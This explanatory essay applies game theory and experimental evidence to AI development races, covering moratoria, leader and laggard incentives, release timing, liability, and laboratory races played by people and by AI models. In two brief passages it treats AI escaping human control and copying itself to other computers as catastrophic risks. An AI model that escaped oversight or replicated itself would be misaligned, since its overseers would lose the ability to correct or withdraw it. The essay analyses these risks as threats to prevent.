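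At a 5% risk, A may also be tempted to train in secret. Suppose B has signed a contract to copy A, and inspectors tell B what A is doing. If A trains in secret, it gets 50 if the inspectors miss it and −45 if they catch it in time for B to respond. Holding back is better for A only if the inspectors would catch secret training more than about 53% of the time. False alarms raise this threshold because they make B race against an innocent rival. If the inspectors wrongly accuse an honest A 10% of the time, they need to catch a cheating A about 67% of the time.

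Inspections could therefore support the contract even if they were far too weak to establish the truth beyond doubt. The contract also avoids Bagwell's problem, because B must act on the inspectors' report whatever B privately believes. But detecting A's training run after it has finished counts as a miss. If training becomes faster, inspectors have less time to catch it, and the same inspection system will deter less.

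The first move must also be hard to undo. If A can restart a paused project next week, B knows only that A is holding back for now. A would need to do something costly to reverse, such as selling its chips or depositing money that it would forfeit by restarting. Even then, its staff would still know how to build the system. A developer may find it easier to convince rivals that it will race than that it will hold back. Once it has paid for a huge data centre, it can't get all the money back, so it has less to save by slowing down, and rivals can see the building.

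### What people do when they move in turn

Backward induction predicts that neither player will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other. Experimenters have tested this prediction by paying people according to their choices. In these experiments, cooperating corresponds to holding back and defecting to racing.

In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) ran the game with subjects in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each subject played ten times, always with a new partner, and learned the outcome after each game. The first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than any other variable, so the second movers were returning a favour rather than being generous to everyone. They returned it less often when doing so cost them more, and cooperation declined over the ten games.

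In one version, Clark and Sefton doubled the temptation (the payoff from defecting against a cooperator), and significantly fewer second movers returned cooperation. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) note in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that mutual cooperation no longer gave the pair the most money in total in this version. Some subjects may therefore have defected because cooperation had become less worthwhile for the pair, not only out of greed.

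Later experiments had each subject decide how to reply to either first move, so researchers could count the people who would return cooperation. In Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, 96 students in Zurich played once. As second movers, 47% cooperated after cooperation and 16% cooperated after defection. As first movers, 56% cooperated. Those who would cooperate only in reply to cooperation were the most willing to cooperate first, and 92% of them did, compared with 29% of those who would always defect as second movers.

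Part of the reason is that people expected others to be like themselves. Those who would cooperate only if the other person did estimated, on average, a 67% chance that others would return cooperation, while those who always defected estimated 35%. If developers think the same way, a developer that intends to exploit its rival's restraint will also be reluctant to show restraint first.

In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had 106 online workers and 143 British students play eight versions of the game with different payoffs. On average across the games, about 50% of the workers and 44% of the students cooperated if the first mover did, including a few who would also have cooperated after defection. But most people changed their behaviour from game to game, and only 13% of the workers and 10% of the students matched the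 first mover's choice in all eight.

Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points. In every pair of games that differed only in the temptation payoff, fewer people chose a strategy of matching the first mover when that payoff was 800 than when it was 600. The average fall was about 9 percentage points in each group, although not all the differences were statistically significant. The largest fall, among the online workers, was from 44% to 27%. People were also more likely to match the first mover when defecting would have made the first mover lose more points.

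A simple model of altruism fits this pattern. Suppose a second mover gives some weight to the first mover's payoff and the rest to its own. It will return cooperation if the weight on the first mover's payoff is greater than G/(G + L), where G is the second mover's gain from defecting and L is the first mover's resulting loss. In the running example at a 5% risk, if B races after A has held back, B gains 50 and A loses 140, so the required weight is 50/190, or about 26%. The required weight falls as the risk approaches the 10% crossover, from 41% at a 2% risk to 11% at an 8% risk.

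At a 5% risk, A would need to be 68% sure that B would hold back in return before holding back first was worthwhile. If B did so only 47% of the time, as the Zurich students did, A would get about −74 on average by holding back, compared with −45 by racing. Even 47% may be optimistic, because the students were individuals playing anonymously for small sums, while a chief executive or head of government has to answer to investors or voters for giving up a lead. On this evidence, goodwill is too unreliable to replace a binding promise.

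Whether taking turns increases cooperation also depends on who is playing. Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, compared students with female prison inmates. Students who moved first cooperated more often than students who moved simultaneously, but the inmates showed no such difference. The two groups behaved alike as second movers.

The effect of taking turns also depends on the payoffs. In Ghidoni and Suetens (2020), *The effect of sequentiality on cooperation in repeated games*, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end. Taking turns raised the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were moderate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong. Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma, so with moderate incentives each player was mainly unsure whether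 the other would cooperate, much like developers facing a 15% risk.

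## Who has more reason to hold back, the leader or the laggard?

So far the two developers have been equals. Suppose instead that A leads and would win a mutual race 70% of the time if no catastrophe occurred. The payoffs for winning, losing, catastrophe and mutual restraint stay the same.

Without a catastrophe, the race is now worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40, to A and −40 to B. With a probability q of catastrophe, it is worth 40(1 − q) − 900q, or 40 − 940q, to A. Mutual restraint is worth 0, so A prefers to race whenever q is below 40/940, or about 4.3%. B prefers mutual restraint at any level of risk, because the race is worth −40 − 860q to B, which is always negative.

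At a 2% risk, A therefore expects 21 from a mutual race and B expects −57. B would sign an agreement to hold back, but A would refuse, and one refusal is enough for a deadlock. B's contract to copy A, which worked for equals, fails here because A would rather have both race than have both hold back. Better inspections wouldn't help either, since A isn't worried about cheating. B would have to offer something else that A values. For example, a payment between 21 and 57 would leave both better off than racing.

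A bigger lead makes deadlock possible at higher risks. A leader that would win 60% of the time prefers the race when the risk is below about 2.2%, and one that would win 90% of the time prefers it below about 8.2%. This threshold can rise no higher than the 10% crossover, because a leader that is certain to win is in effect racing alone. Above 10% the game is a stag hunt, as it is for equals, but the leader needs more reassurance than the laggard because it has more to lose by staying out of a race that it would probably win. At a 15% risk, the leader must be about 70% sure that the laggard will hold back, while the laggard need only be about 50% sure of the leader.

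On these figures, which assume that an agreement wipes out A's lead, the laggard has more reason to hold back. Suppose the agreement instead lets both developers continue carefully, at no risk, so that A still wins 70% of the time. Mutual restraint is then worth 40 to A and −40 to B. Both prefer it to a mutual race that carries any risk, so there is no deadlock.

B now has more reason to break the agreement. A developer that breaks it and races alone still gets 100 − 1000q on average. Cheating therefore benefits A only if the risk is below 6%, but it benefits B whenever the risk is below 14%. So a laggard may break an agreement that preserves the leader's lead, though the leader may refuse one that erases it.

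### A moratorium that preserves the lead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between two states in which a pause preserves the lead. Pausing means putting safety first, and one of the states still wins in the end. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead. A state that races against a paused rival improves its chances, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping control.

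A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state. In the running example, W is 1 and C is 4, because the gap between losing and catastrophe is four times the gap between winning and losing.

If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1

R is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight advantage in capability or speed almost decides the race. R is smaller for the leader than for the laggard, so the leader will pause at a lower C. The leader is already likely to win, so it has less to gain from speed. With σ at 0.1, racing while the rival pauses raises a leader's chance of winning from 70% to 91%, and a laggard's from 30% to 66%.

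If its rival races, a state needs a higher C before it will pause. The formula is similar, but (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) replaces the first two factors. The table gives the values of C at which each state starts to pause when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races |
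|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Self-interest can support a moratorium once C is high enough that the laggard would rather pause than race when the leader pauses. In the running example, C is 4, which is high enough in all three rows. With a leader at 50% or 70%, a mutual race is also an equilibrium, so the states face a stag hunt. With a leader at 90%, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too.

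A large lead has the opposite effect when C is lower. If C is 2 and the leader is at 90%, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "Subversion". The laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. If C is 2 and the leader is at 70%, both states race. The leader would join a mutual pause, but it knows the laggard wouldn't. Somebody trying to steer this game should therefore try to influence the laggard, whereas in a deadlock the leader is the obstacle.

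A moratorium is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. It is also easier to sustain when the technology is more uncertain, because speed then matters less in deciding who wins. For two equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the C needed for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the C at which pausing is the only equilibrium from 8.9 to about 2.2.

The paper concedes that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit. This shows growing concern, but C measures the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning. If governments have also come to value winning more, C may not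 have risen.

It is also doubtful that a real moratorium would preserve the lead. During a pause, a laggard could study the leader's published research, hire its staff or steal its models. A leader that expected to lose its lead would be in the situation described in the first example, where it might prefer to race.

### When laggards give up

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a single choice, so neither state can catch up or fall further behind. In the 1980s, economists studied how firms catch up or fall behind in races for a patent.

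One model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) has two firms that must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost. It sees its rival's effort only after the period ends. When the firms are level, both take two steps per period, as long as the finish is close enough for the prize to cover the cost. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period.

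Backward induction explains why the distant laggard quits. Even if it took two steps while the leader took one, it would still be behind in the next period. Being one step behind is worth nothing on average, because the expected gain from trying to catch up only equals what the laggard spends on the attempt. The distant laggard therefore has no reason to spend anything to reach that position.

A firm that is one step behind sometimes keeps competing. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4, two steps cost 12, and the leader has three steps left. In equilibrium the laggard drops out about 91% of the time and otherwise takes two steps. The leader takes two steps about 68% of the time, in case the laggard is still trying. The laggard still has a chance because the leader sees its effort only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues show that as this delay shrinks to zero, firms compete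 only when they are exactly level. If AI developers' progress were more visible, the laggard might therefore quit, ending the race and leaving the leader with a monopoly.

In other models, the change is more gradual. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, with both firms working harder if the follower catches up.

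A firm that leaves a patent race at least stops paying for research. In the running example, the laggard, B, still loses 100 if it quits and the leader wins safely. At a 5% risk, B therefore gains 57 by joining a race that it has a 30% chance of winning, and it would quit only if racing cost more than that. If its chance of winning were 5%, it would quit at any cost above 9.5. A company can turn to another product, so it may behave like the firms in these models, but a state that expects its rival to dominate it has no comparable alternative.

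Laggards that stay in may also take more chances. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), each competitor can make steady progress or gamble on a method with uncertain results. The follower gambles, however poor the average return, because steady work would leave it behind, and it drops out if it falls too far back. The leader usually makes steady progress. But if the gamble is slightly better on average, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to quitting, to force the follower out. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson (2004) similarly found that patient players take risks when well behind and play safe when well ahead.

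These gambles risk only the gambler's own progress. But if a laggard in AI gambled on a training method that made its system harder to control, the leader would also be in danger. A moderate lead could then be less safe for the leader than a tiny lead or a lead so large that the laggard gave up.

### Falling behind in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps.

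Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. It earned a company 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied companies shared it.

Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development. For a company that had done so in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

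If both players are always safe, each gets half the prize plus 1 per round, or 59 on average. If both are always unsafe, each gets half the prize plus 2 per round, which averages 68, times the chance of avoiding a setback. Both do better by being safe if the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. The table gives the average payoffs when each player sticks to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe (each) | Both unsafe (each) | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
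|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With only these two strategies, the game is a deadlock at a maximum risk of 10% and a stag hunt at 60% and 90%. It would be a prisoner's dilemma between about 13% and 51%, a range the experiment didn't test. But players could change their choice in every round, which makes mutual safety much more fragile. Against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that choice carries less than a 7% chance of a setback and raises the player's average payoff from 59 to about 103.

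After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, also didn't predict how they would play.

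The results about race position come from analyses that the researchers added after these predictions failed. The strongest predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, controlling for the player's own last move and position.

Being behind had a weaker and less consistent association with unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the model. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández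 Domingos and Han caution against reading these associations as causal, so the "drives" in their title is too strong.

The rules also gave laggards a reason to be unsafe other than fear of falling behind. A player who was sure to lose could not suffer a setback and earned 1.4 more per round by choosing unsafe development. In a race with a shared hazard, a laggard's carelessness could harm the laggard as well as the leader. The experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a shared catastrophe, because one player's setback never hurt the other.

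The evidence suggests that restraint depends on what a rival does, even when the danger is private. This agrees with the experiments on taking turns, in which the first mover's choice strongly influenced the second mover's. A real developer that sees its rival skip a safety test might respond in the same way, though it would also have to consider regulators, customers and its own staff.

### The same race with AI players

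*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player race with AI models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. An algorithm that grouped similar races found eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano's average behaviour was close to people's, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns, so a model can match people on average without playing as they do.

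The best predictor of a model's choices also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10%, but did so 72% of the time at 60% and 54% at 90%. It was more sensitive to the risk than the human participants, who behaved the same at 60% and 90%.

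Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that laggards take more risks. But when its instructions described it as an executive with a taste for risk, it chose unsafe development more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). This may be partly because unsafe choices move a player forward, so the players most inclined to make them tend to end up in front. The same problem affects the comparison of leaders and laggards among people. GPT-5.4-nano, without such instructions, chose unsafe development about 85% of the time in every position.

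The models may not have understood the race well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. More capable models might do better, but the researchers didn't report this test for the seven models they compared with people.

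Simulated races are a poor substitute for evidence about real leaders and laggards. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a range of risk attitudes, changing the described attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human participants' own risk attitudes made almost no difference to their choices.

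## How large is the advantage of being first, and how much racing does it cause?

In the laboratory races described in the last section, the researchers set the prize for finishing first. Nobody knows how much an AI company gains by being first, but a company that would gain little has little reason to hurry.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe how an early lead could grow. A company can learn from users' prompts and corrections where its model falls short, so a company with more users can train a better model, which then attracts more users. This helps most with unusual requests, which are hard to anticipate before release. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback could help companies that keep their models private pull ahead of those that give them away. But Choi and colleagues cite research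 arguing that the effect is weaker when rivals can get the same data, or when additional data soon stops improving the model much.

Users may also find it hard to switch. A personal agent that has learned someone's habits is more useful than a new one, and a business that has built its software around one model has to pay to rebuild it around another.

The most important source of advantage may be AI that speeds up AI research. A lab whose internal models are better than its rivals' can use them to build the next generation faster, even without releasing a product. If this makes the leader 10% faster than its closest rival, its lead grows by about 1.2 months a year. But the lead shrinks if the rival recovers more than that by copying the leader.

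### How long does a lead last?

Marketing researchers once thought the first company in a market had a large and lasting advantage. Studies in the 1980s found that pioneers had an average market share of 29%. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) pointed out that most of these studies relied on one database, which included only surviving businesses. Companies in the database also classified themselves, and 52% said they were pioneers.

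Golder and Tellis used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that had failed. They defined a category's pioneer as the first company to sell a product in it. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. The gap was much shorter in mainframe computers, where Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951, IBM followed in 1953, and IBM dominated the market by 1955.

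Market leadership can last for decades. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983. This list records which brands were ahead in 1923, not which entered first, so it doesn't show that pioneers have an advantage, though people often cite it as evidence that they do.

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality. Both conditions seem to apply to AI, where a new model can be much better than last year's. However, consumer products don't help develop their own successors, as AI might, so the study can't rule out that a lead in AI would help the leader extend it.

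OpenAI is still ahead of Google in chatbot users, but its head start didn't stop a rich competitor from reaching a billion people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its rival, now called Gemini, to the public about four months later. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). OpenAI's lead is larger than the gap between these two numbers, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month.

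Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give some idea of how quickly others can match a new capability. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Other measures give different estimates of how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post that draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, finds that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

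Even a single model's lag depends on the measure used. The open-weight model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, then seven months old, on a composite of four tests by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, but on the index it matched only Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old.

On any of these measures, a technical lead over open-weight models lasts months rather than years, but it may still be valuable. Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A company can therefore stay ahead if it keeps improving its models, even though others copy everything it does. Askell and colleagues argued that a weak first-mover advantage would mean less racing, but an advantage that is large and brief might mean more, because a developer has to win it again every few months.

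### Going early to avoid going second

When the first to release gets an advantage, everyone can end up releasing too soon. Suppose two firms are developing similar products and can release on the first day of any month. A product is worth 10 for each month of development, up to 120 after a year. Whoever releases first gets 70% of its product's value. The other firm then does best to develop its product for the full year, and gets 30% of 120, or 36.

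If both wait for the full year, they share the market and get 60 each. But a firm that releases after 11 months gets 70% of 110, or 77. Its rival can foresee this and would rather release after 10 months for 70 than come second for 36. The same reasoning leads to earlier and earlier releases, until month 6, when the first firm gets 42. Neither firm would release at month 5, because the first firm would then get only 35, less than the 36 it could get by coming second. If the firms could release at any moment, the first would do so after a little over five months and both would get 36.

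Economists use the term preemption for moving early to beat a rival. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes being first worth no more than being second, because the firms use up the advantage by hurrying. Somebody who looked only at the two firms' profits might wrongly conclude that there had never been a first-mover advantage.

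Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms waiting and adopting together at a late date is an equilibrium. In the example, a firm gains by releasing a month early only if the first firm's share is above about 55%. At 54%, it would get 59.4 by releasing early and 60 by waiting, so both firms can wait for the full year. Someone trying to steer the outcome therefore doesn't have to eliminate the first-mover advantage to stop this kind of race.

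*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, applies the idea to AI and finds that a larger share for the first firm leads to earlier release. Qi gives the example of December 2025, when Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI after Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks. OpenAI moved resources away from planned products to respond faster. This shows that the company cared about its position, but a company would also do this if customers bought the best product, whoever released it first.

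### Test it or release it?

Choi and colleagues model the release timing of two firms, each with an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first of two periods, or test it in the first and release it in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and the firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. Releasing a product always reveals whether it is safe, but a test may miss a problem.

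Suppose a safe product earns a monopolist 100 in each period, an unsafe one incurs a liability of 100, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and tests catch every unsafe product. A firm that releases alone in the first period loses 10 on average in that period. The firms would learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't learn from testing, so they would wait if they acted together.

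They may not do so if they act separately. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later. Firms that release at the same time split both the sales and the liability. The table gives each firm's average profit over the two periods for different first-mover shares, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two products' risks. A correlation of 0 means the risks are independent, and 1 means the products are either both safe or both unsafe.

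| First firm's share if a rival joins later | Both wait (each) | Release while rival waits | Wait while rival releases | Both release (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.7 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| 70% | 28.7 | 25.2 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| 90% | 28.7 | 31.7 | 15.6 | 23.7 |

With a 60% share, each firm is better off waiting, whatever the other does. With a 90% share, each is better off releasing early, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 70% share, the game is a stag hunt. Each firm prefers to wait if its rival waits, but if the rival releases early, the firm prefers to do the same, because sharing the early loss is better than arriving late in a market the rival already dominates. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

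When testing is this good, correlation between the firms' risks makes a race more likely. If the products are probably either both safe or both unsafe, a firm with a safe product will probably face a competitor later, which is when a large market share is useful. With an 80% share, the firms would be in a stag hunt if their risks were independent and in a prisoner's dilemma if they were identical. Choi and colleagues think AI risks are correlated because so many systems derive from a few underlying models.

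The model requires a risk as high as 55% only because the liability in this example is low. An early release loses money in its first period whenever the chance of an unsafe product exceeds 1/(1 + L), where L is the liability as a multiple of the profit. If the liability were nine times the profit, the threshold would be 10%. The same formula gave the 10% crossover in the running example.

### Waiting for somebody else to try it

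Choi and colleagues also find the opposite failure, in which each firm waits for its rival to release first. Suppose the risks are identical, so one firm's release reveals whether the other's product is safe. Tests catch only 75% of unsafe products, the risk is 60% and the first firm's later share is 60%. If both firms release early, each gets 10. If both wait, each gets 6.9, because their tests sometimes miss the danger. If only one releases early, it gets 4 and the firm that waits gets 16.

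Each firm therefore waits whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both released. This too is a prisoner's dilemma, but here releasing is the cooperative choice, because the firm that releases first pays for information that its rival gets free.

Choi and colleagues divide outcomes into three regimes, according to the risk and the first-mover share. They set the liability equal to the profit and weight both periods equally. With a first-mover share of 70%, a race to the bottom can occur when the risk is between 50% and about 58%. Between 58% and 73%, too few firms may release early. Above 73%, no firm would release early whether they competed or coordinated, so competition causes no distortion. Raising the share to 90% raises the upper limit of the race range to about 64%.

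Whether either failure happens within its range depends on the quality of testing and the correlation. These boundaries also apply only if firms choose the better equilibrium when there are two. If fear of missing out leads them to the worse one, races occur over a much wider range.

"Too few" here means too few to maximize the firms' combined profits. But Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do enough harm and the two periods matter equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. The argument for experimenting on the market also depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but it may be unable to withdraw an AI that has copied itself to other computers.

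### How much should a developer pay for the harm?

A firm ignores some of the harm from an unsafe product, but it also ignores some of the benefit from a safe one, since customers usually gain more than they pay. Choi and colleagues show that these two errors cancel out for a monopolist if

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers, both as multiples of the firm's profit. Suppose consumers gain three times as much as the firm earns, and a catastrophe would cost society 100 times the firm's profit. The right liability is then 25 times the profit. The firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all of it, it would be too cautious.

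This rule aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but it doesn't stop a race, because each firm can still gain at the other's expense by going first. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend making AI systems less alike and reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models. They concede that governments may have little influence over either, and that direct regulation of releases may be necessary.

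*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a harsher result with the winner-takes-all model described in the first section, in which developers race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Suppose the prize is 100, deploying costs 10, and there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 900. The developer that deploys gets −60 on average and the other gets −135, so each would rather be the one to deploy, even at an expected loss. The paper calls this the "suicide region". If each developer stood to lose 9,000 instead, the average payoffs would be −1,275 and −1,350, still 75 apart.

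This result compares going first with going second, not with a world in which nobody deploys. If the rival would hold back, waiting is worth 0 and the size of the catastrophe matters again. The paper assumes the race is already under way, so it describes a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy. In the running example, such a developer also races at a 15% risk.

To remove the suicide region, the paper proposes making the developer that deploys liable for 2D, where D is now the harm to one developer. In the example, it would owe 1,800 on top of its own loss, so it would deploy only if the prize were at least 329, where the two developers together break even. The paper acknowledges that nobody could put up collateral for twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still make developers more careful.

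As before, a developer that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has an extra reason to race. If it thinks its AI is 10 percentage points less likely to cause the catastrophe, it gains another 90 by going first, and the gain would be larger if the catastrophe were worse.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more slowly companies would develop AI if they didn't compete. The model follows three labs through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable and keeps that share fixed throughout. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

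A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys everything they all stand to gain. Without a catastrophe, each lab has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize equal to half the industry's total value. Arriving early only moderately improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A one-month lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises that chance from 33% to 35%, and a one-year lead raises it to 55%.

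Slowing down gives safety research more time, so a lab knows more by the time it reaches each dangerous capability. But it also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay, measured in cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. A month worth 8.3% reduces H by 0.083, which lowers the probability to about 73%.

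A lab will accept another month of delay only if its value exceeds a certain hurdle. If all the labs slow down together, the only cost is waiting longer for their profits, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. A single rule for all the labs that maximized their combined payoff would therefore keep slowing them until another month was worth only 0.25%.

A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard. Others benefit too, but the lab counts only its own benefit. To offset the same 0.25% loss from waiting, the month has to be worth three times as much, or 0.75%. The additional 0.50% reflects the harm to others that the lab ignores.

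The lab also falls behind in the contest for the prize, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5%. This loss must also be multiplied by three, adding 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle. The full hurdle for a racing lab is therefore 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The table shows what happens if one or both of the forces behind the race are removed.

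| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count the harm to others but compete for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs ignore the harm to others but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

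The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether you remove the contest before or after the labs' disregard for harm to others. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from removing both. If the labs already count the harm to others, the chance starts at 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%.

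Both calculations are correct. The two forces multiply, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its chance at the prize. Either force alone would lead the labs to spend only a few percent of their computing power on capabilities, so a policy that weakened either one could slow the race a great deal.

### The numbers are a scenario

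None of these figures is a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *How to pace the US frontier*, and assumes that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities. The 7.5% isn't a measurement of the prize either, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed. That strength therefore had to account for whatever racing the other two forces couldn't explain.

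If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would spend 8% of their computing power on capabilities and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest would account for 69% of the reduction when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average. If that chance were below about 12%, the labs would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even with no prize, because they would gain so little from delay. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume development at full speed.

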